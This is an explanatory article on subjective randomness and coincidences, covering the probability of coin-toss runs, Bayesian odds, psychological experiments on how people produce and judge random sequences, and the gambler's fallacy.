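# Subjective randomness and the perception of coincidences

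## What probability theory says about random sequences

Subjective randomness is people's sense that some events look like chance while others seem to call for an explanation. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1950s, mostly by asking people to invent sequences of coin tosses or to judge how random a sequence or a grid of black and white squares looks. The perception of coincidences is a related subject. Someone runs into an old schoolfriend on a street in a foreign city and finds it hard to believe that the meeting was chance, although so many people travel that such meetings are bound to happen to someone. In both subjects, people's reactions depart from the predictions of probability theory, and researchers disagree about whether the reactions are errors or reasonable answers to a different question from the one the experimenter asked.

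When a fair coin is tossed eight times, the sequences HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT are equally likely. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, by Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, reports that most people asked which is more likely choose the second. Coin tosses are independent, which means that the outcome of one toss doesn't affect the probabilities for any other, and the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance of a head on the first toss is 1/2, the chance of a head followed by a tail is 1/2 × 1/2, and any sequence of eight outcomes specified in advance has probability (1/2)⁸, or 1/256. Getting some mixture of heads and tails is more likely than getting all heads, but the question compares two exact sequences.

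The calculation assumes that heads and tails are equally likely, which is very nearly true of real coins. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023) reports 350,757 tosses by hand and estimates the probability of heads at 0.500 (±0.002) when the starting side was random. It also reports that some people's tosses slightly favour whichever side faced up at the start. A person who always tossed the coin from the position in which it last landed would therefore get slightly more repeats than the theory predicts, but the effect is negligible for the puzzle.

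### Runs and alternations

Two measurements describe most of what people notice in a sequence of heads and tails. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same outcome, so HTHTTHTT contains six runs (H, T, H, TT, H, TT) and HHHHHHHH contains one. The alternation rate is the share of neighbouring pairs that differ. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, compute it from the number of runs:

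alternation rate = (number of runs − 1) / (length − 1)

The alternation rate of a sequence is the fraction of neighbouring pairs in which the two outcomes differ. HHHHHHHH has an alternation rate of 0/7, or 0, and HTHTTHTT has a rate of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Each toss of a fair coin has an even chance of differing from the one before, so the alternation rate should be about 0.5. Short sequences often differ considerably from that figure. In 21 tosses, which contain 20 neighbouring pairs, the rate is 0.6 or higher about a quarter of the time, and 0.4 or lower equally often. A sequence with a rate near 0.5 can still follow a pattern. For example, a long sequence that keeps repeating HHTT has a rate of about 0.5, but anyone who has seen the first few repetitions can predict the rest.

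Chance also produces longer runs than most people expect. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least one run of four or more, either heads or tails, is about 0.77. For a run of five or more it is about 0.46. The first figure explains a party trick from Alex Bellos's popular mathematics book *Alex's Adventures in Numberland*, retold in Flying Colours Maths' *Bringing out the big gnus*. One of Bellos's parents tosses a coin 20 times while the other only pretends to, and Bellos picks out the invented list because it has too few long runs. The trick is good but can fail, since nearly a quarter of genuine records of 20 tosses contain no run of four or more.

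Tracking the length of the current run after each toss gives the exact figure. The first toss starts a run of one. Each later toss is equally likely to extend the run by one or to end it and start a new run of one. Once a run reaches four, the sequence counts as a success whatever happens afterwards. The table shows how the probabilities change.

| After toss | Current run is 1 | Current run is 2 | Current run is 3 | A run of four has occurred |
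|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 20 | 0.126 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.768 |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. Half of each value in the first three columns goes to "current run is 1", and the other half moves one column to the right. The same rule works for runs of five if the table has one more column.

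Counting sequences gives the same answer. If a sequence of four or more tosses has no run of four, it ends in a run of one, two or three, and removing that run leaves a shorter sequence with no run of four. The number of such sequences of a given length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the three lengths before it. There are 2, 4, 8, 14 and 26 for lengths one to five, and 242,830 for length 20. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, about 23% therefore have no run of four and about 77% have at least one.

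Long runs are surprising because a run is unlikely at any particular place, even though it is likely somewhere in a long sequence. The probability that any five particular tosses all come out alike is only 6.25%. But 100 tosses offer 96 places where a run of five could begin, and Chance's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler’s Fallacy* puts the probability of at least one such run at 97.2%. For a run of six or more, it is 80.7%.

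Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, gives a rougher argument that needs no table. In 250 tosses there will be about 125 tails, and a run of heads can start only after a tail or on the first toss. About half of those tails, roughly 63, are followed by a head. In about half of these cases, 32, a second head follows, and the halving continues through 16, 8, 4 and 2 until about one run of seven or more heads remains. The exact probability of a run of at least seven heads in 250 tosses is 63%, so the estimate is reasonable. Counting runs of tails as well adds about one toss to the typical longest run.

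The resulting rule of thumb is that the longest run of either outcome in *n* tosses is about log₂ *n* long, the number of times one must double 1 to reach *n*. This is between four and five for 20 tosses, and between six and seven for 100. Doubling the number of tosses lengthens the expected longest run by only one, so enormous numbers of trials produce streaks that look astonishing but are still modest in length. In 1913 a roulette wheel at Monte Carlo landed on black 26 times in a row. The chance that 26 spins chosen in advance all show the same colour is about one in 68 million. Schilling guesses that honest roulette wheels have made half a billion spins in all, for which the formula predicts a longest run of 27.

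### Random processes and random-looking results

The word "random" has two meanings, and the puzzle about the eight tosses depends on switching between them. It can describe a process whose outcomes follow chance, such as independent tosses of a fair coin, or a result, meaning a sequence in which people notice no pattern. The logician George Spencer-Brown drew this distinction in a 1957 book. According to Falk and Konold, he used "primary randomness" for the unpredictability of single events and "secondary randomness" for the lack of pattern in a whole series.

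Most results of a random process look random, but some do not, and a process that is not random can produce results that look random. A fair coin will now and then produce HHHHHHHH. A fixed rule determines every digit of π, yet the digits show no pattern to someone who does not know where they come from. In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, a coin lying heads up may have landed that way after a toss, or somebody may have placed it there. The coin looks the same either way, and whether the result came about by chance depends only on its history.

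Spencer-Brown drew a much more radical conclusion from the distinction. He argued that a series cannot lack every pattern, and that the most one can claim is that it has "no pattern that anyone is likely to look for"; two observers who look for different patterns will disagree about which series are random. From this and related arguments he concluded that the concept of probability in statistics was meaningless. *Spencer-Brown vs. Probability and Statistics* (2011) rejects that conclusion on the ground that a careful mathematical treatment can reconcile the two notions. His point about dependence on an observer has lasted better. Mathematicians can measure pattern without reference to an observer by using algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given sequence), but people recognise only some of the regularities that a program could use.

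The question "which sequence is more likely to occur?" is about the process that produces the sequences. If the coin is fair, both have a probability of 1/256. Someone who chooses HTHTTHTT may instead be judging the result, and reporting that it looks more like a series of coin tosses. Falk and Konold found that a small minority of the people they tested judged the process. These participants gave every sequence the same rating for randomness, because all sequences of the same length are equally probable under chance. In Falk and Konold's view, most of the others realised that they could not observe the source and had to go by the properties of the sequence itself.

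It is reasonable to judge a sequence by its properties when its source is in doubt. A card player who watches an opponent draw four aces in three successive hands wants to know whether the dealing was honest, not the probability of that exact deal, and the cards are evidence about the dealing. The probability of a result if the process was random is different from the probability that the process was random given the result. The two sequences of eight tosses are equally probable if the process was random, but the probability that the process was random may be very different for each.

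### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. It is an elementary consequence of the definition of conditional probability, and it takes its simplest form when there are only two hypotheses to compare. In the usual notation, P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. For a fair coin against a two-headed coin, the rule is

P(fair | data) / P(two-headed | data) = [P(data | fair) / P(data | two-headed)] × [P(fair) / P(two-headed)]

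The last factor is the prior odds, which is how plausible a fair coin is relative to a two-headed one before any toss. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are with a fair coin than with a two-headed one. Their product, on the left, is the posterior odds, the relative plausibility of the two hypotheses given the data.

Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp give a numerical example in *Bayesian models of inductive learning*. Suppose that one coin in a thousand has two heads, so that the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin, and that five tosses give HHHHH. A fair coin produces this sequence with probability 1/32 and a two-headed coin with probability 1. The likelihood ratio of fair to two-headed is therefore 1/32, and the posterior odds are 999/32, or about 31 to 1, still in favour of the fair coin. Five heads are quite strong evidence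 for a two-headed coin, but not enough to outweigh the rarity of such coins. After eight heads, the odds for a fair coin are about 4 to 1. After ten they are almost exactly even, and after twenty they are more than a thousand to 1 in favour of two heads.

If the tosses give HTHTTHTT, any one of the tails is enough to rule out the two-headed coin. The fair coin gives this sequence with probability 1/256, the same as HHHHHHHH, so the two sequences differ as evidence only because of the rival hypothesis. If the rival were a device that always produces HTHTTHTT, the likelihood ratio would favour the device over a fair coin by 256 to 1. Hardly anyone would suspect such a device, because it is hard to see how it would work or why anyone would build it, whereas a two-headed coin is easy to make and obviously useful to a cheat. Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp suggest measuring people's prior beliefs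 by how many heads in a row it takes to make them suspicious. Someone who becomes suspicious of a coin only after between 10 and 20 heads in a row must have prior odds in favour of a fair coin of roughly between a thousand and a million to 1.

Researchers usually write the rule with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

With logarithms to base 2, one unit is a doubling of the odds. Prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the fair coin become about 9.96. Each head halves these odds and so subtracts exactly 1, leaving 4.96 after five heads and just under 0 after ten, where 0 means even odds. The scale is also symmetric. Odds of 32 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis are +5 and odds of 32 to 1 against it are −5, whereas the raw ratios are 32 and about 0.03. The data affect the result only through the log likelihood ratio, so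 that term alone can measure the evidence, separately from prior beliefs.

Tosses can also provide evidence for or against a coin less extreme than the two-headed one. In *Bayesian models of cognition*, Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum imagine a box with two coins, one fair and one that gives heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it ten times. The prior odds are even, so their logarithm is 0 and the posterior odds depend only on the tosses. In base-2 logarithms, each head adds about 0.85 in favour of the biased coin, and each tail adds about 2.32 in favour of the fair one. Ten heads favour the biased coin by about 357 to 1, and HHTHTHTTHT favours the fair coin by about 165 to 1, although a fair coin would produce either sequence with the same probability, 1/1,024.

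## What people judge to be random

In a book on probability first published in 1934, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach predicted that if someone without training in the subject made up a series of events that seemed well shuffled, "there would not be enough runs in it". By "runs" he meant long stretches of one outcome. The formula for the alternation rate also counts a single toss as a run, and by that definition a person who changes outcomes too often produces too many runs, and they are too short.

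Renelle, Budgett and Chernoff suggest in *Making Heads and Tails of Generation Loss* that this remark helped inspire the experiments that followed. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon held up a stack of five pennies in a lecture, pretended to send their faces to 192 students by telepathy, and collected the students' guesses. He wanted to study the tendency to avoid repetition, which earlier researchers had reported in people comparing weights and in rats running mazes. In 1963 Varga described a classroom version of the party trick with the invented coin tosses. Half the class tosses a coin 200 times, the other half makes up 200 tosses, and the teacher judges a list genuine if it has a run longer than five. A fair coin produces such a run in about 96.5% of series of 200 tosses, so the teacher rarely rejects a genuine list.

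Psychologists have tested Reichenbach's conjecture with two kinds of task, which Maya Bar-Hillel and Willem Wagenaar call production and judgment tasks in their review *The perception of randomness*. In a production task, people write, say or type a sequence meant to resemble coin tosses. In a judgment task, they rate or sort finished sequences, or pick the one that looks most like coin tosses. Falk and Konold put more trust in judgment tasks, because someone may know what coin tosses look like but be unable to imitate them, just as many people can recognise a scene but cannot draw it. In some of the earliest experiments, people instead guessed the next symbol in a sequence and then saw whether they were right. They also alternated too often, but the feedback and their theories about the experiment may have influenced their guesses.

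### Alternation rates near 0.6

Falk and Konold converted the results of about a dozen studies to alternation rates. A selection of these rates shows how closely results from the two kinds of task agree.

| What participants did | Length | Alternation rate produced or preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Made up a series of coin tosses | 300 | 0.59 |
| Made up a sequence with 20 of each symbol | 40 | 0.61 |
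| Made up a short sequence | 10 | 0.61 |
| Filled a grid with 50 cells of each colour | 10 × 10 | 0.63 |
| Rated sequences for randomness | 20 or 21 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| Picked the most random of several sequences | 40 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Sorted sequences into "chance", "streak" and "alternate" | 21 | 0.7 to 0.8 |

The excess over 0.5 is small enough to escape notice in a short sequence. Ten tosses contain nine neighbouring pairs, so a rate of 0.61 produces five or six changes, compared with an average of 4.5 by chance. The excess is conspicuous in longer sequences. A rate of 0.59 over 300 tosses produces about 176 changes, and a fair coin produces at least that many in roughly one series out of 750. The effect is greatest on long runs. If each symbol differs from the one before with probability 0.6, only one run in 39 reaches a length of five, compared with one in 16 for a fair coin.

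Part of the excess could come from people wanting equal numbers of heads and tails. Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, describe an experiment by Yaakov Kareev in which people who tried to write random sequences of ten tended to include the most typical number of heads, which is five. Only 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten have exactly five heads. On average, these balanced sequences alternate more than the rest, at a rate of 5/9, or 0.56. Kareev's participants, who made up the short sequences in the table, had a rate of 0.61, so balance can explain only about half of their excess. It explains even less in the sequences of 40, where requiring 20 heads and 20 tails raises the expected rate only to 0.51.

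In a 1975 study, Ruma Falk asked 219 people to rate the randomness of sequences of 21 symbols on a scale from 1 to 20. The alternation rates of the sequences went up in steps from 0.1 to 1.0. The average rating was highest at 0.6. People rated sequences with a rate of 0.6 as more random than those with a rate of 0.4, although the two rates are equally likely by chance.

Falk and Konold compare these ratings with second-order entropy, the amount of new information each symbol provides when the previous one is known. It is one bit when the alternation rate is 0.5 and falls to zero when the symbols alternate perfectly, because each symbol then determines the next. At a rate of 0.6 it is still about 0.97, so the sequences that people rated highest are only slightly more predictable than those with a rate of 0.5. The entropy is the same at 0.4, but people rated those sequences lower.

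Falk found the same preference in two dimensions. She showed 341 people grids of 10 by 10 cells. Here the alternation rate was the share of horizontal and vertical neighbours that differed in colour. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.92, and ratings of randomness again peaked near 0.6. One grid with 50 black and 50 white cells had a rate of 0.51, the average for randomly shuffled cells. People rated it less random than a grid with a rate of 0.63, apparently because patches of one colour made it look clustered.

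Yu, Gunn and colleagues (2018), in *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness*, found the preference across different visual features, senses and ways of presenting the sequence. It also appears when people aren't asked about randomness. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, gave 26 students 36 sequences of Xs and Os, each 41 symbols long, and asked them to imagine what might have produced each one. The students produced 848 usable stories. About a third concerned human performance, such as a basketball player's hits and misses, and 23% concerned devices such as coins, dice and roulette wheels. The share of stories about chance devices rose steadily with the alternation rate. Stories about natural or social processes with lasting phases, such as spells of rain and sunshine, were mostly prompted by sequences that rarely alternated.

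### Telling a fair coin from a biased source

Most judgment tasks have no right or wrong answers, because the experimenter asks only how random a sequence looks. Lopes and Oden (1987), in *Distinguishing Between Random and Nonrandom Events*, used a task with correct answers. Participants saw sequences of eight symbols and judged whether a random or a nonrandom process had generated each one. Half the sequences came from a process equivalent to tossing a fair coin. The rest came from a source biased towards repeating the previous symbol or from one biased towards changing it. Some participants knew nothing about the biased source, others knew which way it was biased, and others learned the correct answer after every trial.

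Participants took long runs and symmetry as signs of a nonrandom process and frequent alternation as a sign of a random one, so they were worse at detecting the source that alternated too much. Feedback and information about the bias both improved their performance. In a second experiment, people with statistical training did better than others but showed the same pattern of errors.

A calculation shows why frequent alternation is a misleading sign of randomness. Suppose the alternating source changes symbol with probability 0.8 at each step. The random-looking HTHTTHTT contains five changes and two repeats. The alternating source produces it with probability ½ × 0.8⁵ × 0.2², or about 0.0066, and a fair coin with probability 1/256, or about 0.0039. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the alternating source. It rises to 6.7 to 1 for six changes and 27 to 1 for seven, while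 four changes favour the coin by 2.4 to 1. If half of the sequences come from each source, the best policy is to attribute a sequence to the alternating source whenever it has five or more changes.

Even this policy is right only 81% of the time, because eight symbols provide little evidence. The same figures apply to a source that repeats with probability 0.8, with changes and repeats swapped. An ideal judge would detect the two biases equally well, so the difference in people's performance comes from how they judge the sequences.

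Griffiths and colleagues note that people also consider symmetrical sequences such as HHHHTTTT unlikely to be random, along with sequences that repeat a block, such as HHTTHHTT. A source that decides at each step only whether to repeat or change gives the same probability to any two sequences of the same length with the same number of changes. HTTHHTTH is symmetrical and HTTHTTTH is not, but each has four changes, so they are equal evidence for or against such a source. Anyone who judged the symmetrical sequence less random in this task was using a feature that did not help distinguish the sources.

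Lopes and Oden explain their results by distinguishing two ways of doing the task. In what they call a null hypothesis mode, people have a notion only of chance and reject it when a sequence seems too odd. In a maximum likelihood mode, they compare how well each of two known sources accounts for the sequence. Participants who had no information about the biased source were mostly limited to the first mode, where it makes sense to notice symmetry because, as far as they knew, the nonrandom process might have produced symmetrical patterns.

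Part of the bias in people's judgments of randomness seems to come from what they can see, in addition to what they know about the alternatives. *Detecting deviations from randomness* compared random sequences, generated from radioactive decay, with sequences that had too many repetitions or too many alternations. In the first four experiments, the instructions did not mention randomness or probability, but people still found it easier to tell the random sequences from those with extra repetitions than from those with extra alternations. Later experiments did mention randomness. When the other sequences alternated too much, people were worse at identifying which sequences were random than at telling the two kinds apart.

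### Minorities, practice and competition

These figures are averages, and some people show the opposite bias. Falk and Konold report that a minority in most studies repeats too often, or regards sequences with extra repetitions as the most random. They also describe mixed evidence on whether a person's bias is the same from task to task. Falk found moderate correlations between individuals' responses to different tasks, and David Budescu found consistent individual styles in producing sequences, but Wiegersma found weak correlations or none. At the group level, there is a link between producing and judging sequences. Lisanby and Lockhead showed people a mixture of sequences and found that they judged those invented by other people to be random more often than those generated by a random process.

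Allen Neuringer, a psychologist at Reed College, doubted that the failure to produce random sequences was a fixed human limitation. He pointed out that nobody had tried to teach people to be random, and that we don't expect someone who has only heard violin concertos to be able to play one. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (1986), he asked seven students to press two keys as randomly as possible in 60 blocks of 100 presses. All seven students' sequences differed from those of a computer's random number generator on at least two of five statistics. The students tended to alternate too little, contrary to the usual finding, which Neuringer attributed to how easy it is to press one key several times quickly.

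The students then received feedback after every block. Neuringer had run the random number generator for 2,000 blocks and divided its scores on each statistic into five bands, with a fifth of the blocks in each. A table showed the students how many of their own blocks fell into each band, and they aimed to fill all five equally. A student who made 50 changes in every block would have failed, because a random process also produces blocks with unusually many or unusually few changes. All seven students learned to match the generator on all five statistics. This took them between 166 and 483 blocks of feedback and, on average, less than six hours of training. When Neuringer took the feedback away, two of the seven still matched the generator on every statistic, and four of the other five did better than they had before training.

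In a second experiment, four high-school students learned to match the generator on ten statistics. Neuringer then checked their final blocks with eight tests on which they had received no feedback. Two students passed all eight and the others passed six. However, when he joined each student's last 6,000 responses into a single series, all four students failed tests for dependence between responses four and five places apart. The students had learned to remove the patterns covered by the feedback and many others, but longer-range patterns remained.

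Competition also makes people's sequences more random. Budescu and Amnon Rapoport had participants play a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the best strategy is to choose at random. An opponent who noticed that a player changed choices 60% of the time could bet on a change and win 60% of the rounds, so players had a reason to be unpredictable. According to Falk and Konold, the players came closer to randomness than a control group given the usual instructions, which produced alternation rates of 0.58 and 0.59 in two of Budescu and Rapoport's studies. The game may also have kept players from dwelling on their earlier choices.

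### What comes to mind

Recent production experiments use more varied items than heads and tails. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked 20 people to name random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. In one condition every height was supposed to be equally likely, and in the other they were supposed to be as common as in the population. Most participants produced noticeably different distributions in the two conditions. The researchers reshuffled each person's answers 10,000 times to find out what independent choices would look like. People repeated the previous height 1.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% in the reshuffled lists, and moved to the adjacent height 22% of the time, compared with 7%. They also switched between going up and going down less often than expected by chance.

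Castillo and colleagues explain these habits by local sampling. They propose that the mind draws each new item by taking a small random step from the last one and favouring plausible values, much as some statistical algorithms do. The best-fitting version also has momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Across all the comparisons, it did far better than a rival model in which people apply learned rules, such as counting upwards, and occasionally switch between them. Local sampling is less successful at explaining why people avoid repetition, the habit closest to over-alternation with coins. In two of the three comparisons, the sampling models repeated items more often than people did. The rival model reproduced the low number of repeats, and for one set of newly learned syllables it fit 19 of 20 participants best.

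If local sampling is a general ability, people's sequences should show the same patterns when nobody asks for randomness. In *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* (2026), Castillo and four co-authors asked people to produce sequences both at random and simply as items came to mind. The two sets deviated from randomness in almost the same ways, and each person's peculiarities appeared in both. This strengthens Falk and Konold's case against production tasks. If asking for randomness changes so little, the sequences may reflect how items come to mind more than what people believe about chance. However, the study used richer material than coin tosses, and people may find it easier to check a sequence against an idea of randomness when there are only two outcomes.

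The pace at which people respond also matters. In *People Need About Five Seconds to be Random*, Castillo, Leon Villagra and colleagues (2024) varied how fast people named lifespans and heights, and report that people could produce a random item every four to five seconds. This time varied widely between individuals but was consistent for each person. Experiments that require several responses a second may therefore show more dependence between neighbouring items than those that let participants take their time.

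Other researchers measure the biases separately. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (2025) describes a model with one parameter for the tendency to repeat a number too rarely or too often, and another for the distance between consecutive numbers. Separate parameters are useful because a person can avoid repeats and still stay close to the previous number, as the participants who named heights did.

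### Objections to the tasks

Ayton, Hunt and Wright (1989), in *Psychological conceptions of randomness*, argue that the tasks are logically problematic and that the biases may be artefacts of the experiments. They add that even if the biases generalise, people may still reason well enough about regularities in the real world. Farmer, Warren and Hahn, in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, cite this critique and a 2002 review by Raymond Nickerson when they warn that randomness is itself a troublesome notion, which complicates the interpretation of such experiments.

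The wording of the instructions can itself lead people to avoid simple patterns. In *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), participants were asked to write ten letters that would "look as random as possible", so that another person would believe they were truly random. Someone following this instruction should avoid AAAAAAAAAA, even though a random process could produce it. The participants' sequences were more complex on average than truly random ones because they avoided the simplest patterns.

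Other experimenters ask for the output of a random process but reward something else. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) describes a data set in which 537 online workers each wrote 50 strings of eight tosses, "just like what we would get if we flipped a coin". They were to be paid only if a computer program could not confidently identify their strings as written by a human. A fair coin gives eight heads or eight tails about once in 128 strings, but a worker who wanted the money had a reason to avoid both. Some workers ignored the instructions and wrote the same string all 50 times.

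These objections are strongest against production tasks and ratings of how random something looks. They are weaker against Lopes and Oden's task, where each sequence had a definite source and people still misjudged alternation, and against the experiments whose instructions never mentioned randomness.

Neuringer points out that an infinite random series of 1s and 2s contains every finite sequence somewhere, including a million 1s in a row, so no finite sequence is certain to be non-random. Tests can't prove that a sequence is random either, since another test might always reveal a pattern. Researchers can only say how unusual a sequence would be for a random process, by the statistics they have chosen. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, note that critics find studies hard to compare because they use so many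 different statistics.

Researchers can also share the bias they study. In 1962 Alberoni showed participants a supposedly random sequence of 49 symbols, and they all perceived it as random. The symbol changed in 39 of the 48 neighbouring pairs, an alternation rate of 0.81. A fair coin tossed 49 times produces at least that many changes about once in 130,000 attempts. Falk and Konold suspect that Alberoni made the sequence up himself as a good example of randomness.

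## The gambler's fallacy: resemblance or limited experience

After five heads in a row, many people feel that a tail is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, although the trials are independent. Someone who believed this would switch between heads and tails too often when inventing coin tosses, so psychologists have long treated over-alternation as a sign of the fallacy. One main explanation is that people expect even a short sequence to resemble the process that produced it. The other is that people have learned from real random sequences but have seen only short stretches, which are more likely to contain HHHT than HHHH.

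### Representativeness

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1972) gave the first explanation in *Subjective Probability*. They proposed that people often judge how likely a result is by how much it resembles its supposed source, and they called this resemblance representativeness. Most of their evidence came from short written questions that they gave to about 1,500 Israeli high-school students.

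The most famous question describes a survey of all families with six children in a city. In 72 of the families, the exact order of births was girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl (GBGBBG). The students estimated how many families had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, so a good estimate is 72. But 75 of the 92 students gave a lower number, and the median estimate was 30.

The students might have ignored the order and compared families with one girl to families with three. Six orders have one girl and 20 have three, so an estimate of about 22 would then be sensible. But the same students also judged BBBGGG to be less common than GBBGBG, though both have three girls, so they were paying some attention to the order.

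People also expect chance to produce slightly uneven totals. Another question described a game that distributes 20 marbles at random among five named children, and asked whether four marbles each or 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, in that order, would be more common over many rounds. Of 52 students, 36 chose the uneven result, although the even one is 1.25 times as likely. Kahneman and Tversky thought the students had answered as if the question were about every split in which one child gets five marbles, another three and the rest four. There are 20 such splits, and together they are 16 times as likely as the even one.

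A sample's size does not make it look more or less like its source, so Kahneman and Tversky predicted that people would ignore sample size. Separate groups of students estimated how often a region with about 10, 100 or 1,000 births a day would have various percentages of boys. Their estimates were practically the same for all three sizes. But the probability of more than 60 boys in 100 births is about 1.8%, while the probability of more than 600 in 1,000 is roughly one in ten billion.

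Kahneman and Tversky called the underlying mistake a belief in the law of small numbers. Under the law of large numbers, the proportions in a very large sample will almost certainly be close to those of its source. People, including trained researchers, expect the same of small samples. At two professional meetings, Kahneman and Tversky asked psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that ten more people, analyzed separately, would also give one. The right answer is slightly below 50%, but the median estimate was 85%.

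Kahneman and Tversky call this belief local representativeness when people apply it to the parts of a sequence. People expect every short stretch of coin tosses, not only the whole series, to contain about as many heads as tails. Someone who expects this of every four tosses will expect a tail after HHH, because HHHT is closer to an even split than HHHH. If short stretches did balance in this way, the gambler would be right to expect a tail.

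This explanation relies on resemblance, which has no agreed measure. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that "no general definition is available", and confined themselves to cases where it seemed obvious which result was more representative. They suggested that HTTHTH and its equivalents are the only sequences of six tosses that look really random, and that perhaps no sequence of four does. They offered this as their own impression, without a rule that other researchers could apply. Reimers and colleagues report similar complaints from other psychologists. Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1996 that such loosely specified ideas can explain almost any result after the fact. Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer noted in 2004 that researchers had used representativeness to explain both the gambler's fallacy and the opposite belief, that a streak will continue.

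### Reversing the birth-order question

The birth-order question is also weaker evidence than it seemed. Kahneman and Tversky always gave the number of families with the more representative order and asked for an estimate of the less representative one. Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022), in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, tested both directions with 388 students at the University of California at San Diego. In the original direction, 71.5% judged the less representative order to be less common, much as in 1972. When students instead learned that 72 families had the less representative order (BGBBBB or BBBGGG) and estimated the number with the more representative one, only 16.9% judged the less representative order to be less common, and 56.9% judged it to be more common.

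Leong and colleagues attribute this to how people make comparisons in conversation. Speakers usually compare a less important or less typical thing with a more important or typical one. For example, people rarely say that the station is next to the kiosk, but they do say that the kiosk is next to the station. A student who reads that 72 families had a certain order may therefore infer that the questioner chose that order because it is common.

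To check this, the researchers wrote a version about coloured marbles, where neither answer is more representative. Students were told that an assortment had 72 red marbles and estimated the number of blue ones, or the other way round. In both cases, about 70% thought the colour whose number they were given was more common. In a third experiment, 318 students took the role of the question writer. They were told which of the two birth orders was relatively common, and chose which one to mention first, with the number 72. When GBGBBG was the common order, 92.4% chose it, compared with only 13.8% when it was the rare one.

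Resemblance still had a small effect. When the question gave the number for BGBBBB, 21.3% of students judged that order less common than the mixed one, while only 6.5% gave the corresponding answer about marbles. The experiment therefore suggests that most of the effect in the birth-order question comes from its wording, but it does not show that resemblance is unimportant in other tasks. Kahneman and Tversky's question about the five children gave no number for either result, so the wording explanation does not apply to it.

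### Gamblers and professional decision-makers

Casinos provide evidence from people who are betting their own money. In *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand*, Croson and Sundali (2005) analysed security videotapes of roulette players and found "small but significant biases" consistent with those in laboratory experiments. According to *The Roulette Wheel* (Pfeifer, 2008), a teaching case based on their data, the sample covered 904 spins of one wheel in Nevada over 18 hours of play, with 22,527 bets on single numbers.

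In a second analysis, Sundali and Croson (2006), in *Biases in casino betting*, compared each player's bets with how often each number had come up since that player arrived. A player who believes in the gambler's fallacy should avoid numbers that have come up more often than expected, and a player who thinks that some numbers are "hot" should favour them. The bets were consistent with biased beliefs, but players differed greatly. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, likewise describe the gambler's fallacy as occurring reliably in some observers but not in others.

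Roulette players have little reason to unlearn the fallacy. A bet on any of the 38 numbers on an American wheel loses 5.26% on average, whatever happened on earlier spins, so a player who avoids recent numbers does no worse than anyone else.

The fallacy is more harmful when someone has to judge a series of separate cases on their merits. A judge who has just granted asylum to several applicants might feel that the next is unlikely to deserve it, and so refuse someone who would have succeeded on another day. In 2016 the economists Chen, Moskowitz and Shue published evidence of the fallacy in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Reimers and colleagues cite this work as a sign that such biases are not limited to experiments in which participants have little at stake.

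### Why HHHH takes longer to appear than HHHT

The second explanation of the fallacy starts from how long different sequences of coin tosses take to appear. In four tosses, HHHT and HHHH each have a probability of 1/16. But when a coin is tossed repeatedly, HHHT takes 16 tosses on average to appear for the first time, and HHHH takes 30.

Both people must first get HHH, which takes 14 tosses on average. The next toss gives each of them an even chance of finishing, but failure costs them different amounts. The person waiting for HHHT fails by tossing a fourth head. The last three tosses are then still HHH, so the next toss gives another even chance. This person needs two more tosses on average after the first HHH, making 16 in all. The person waiting for HHHH fails by tossing a tail and has to start again from the beginning. If the average wait is W, then

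W = 14 + 1 + W/2

which gives W = 30. The figure of 14 comes from the same reasoning. The average wait is 2 tosses for the first head, 6 for HH and 14 for HHH.

A similar difference appears when the number of tosses is fixed. In 20 tosses, the probability that HHHT appears at least once is about 0.75, and for HHHH it is about 0.48. Yet both strings appear an average of 17/16, or about 1.06, times, because a string of four can begin in 17 places and each string has a 1/16 chance of appearing in each place.

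This is because copies of HHHH can overlap, unlike copies of HHHT. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, four contain HHHT (HHHTH, HHHTT, HHHHT and THHHT) and three contain HHHH (HHHHH, HHHHT and THHHH). But HHHHH contains HHHH twice, so each string appears four times in total. In longer sequences, copies of HHHH come in clusters with wide gaps between them, while copies of HHHT are spread more evenly.

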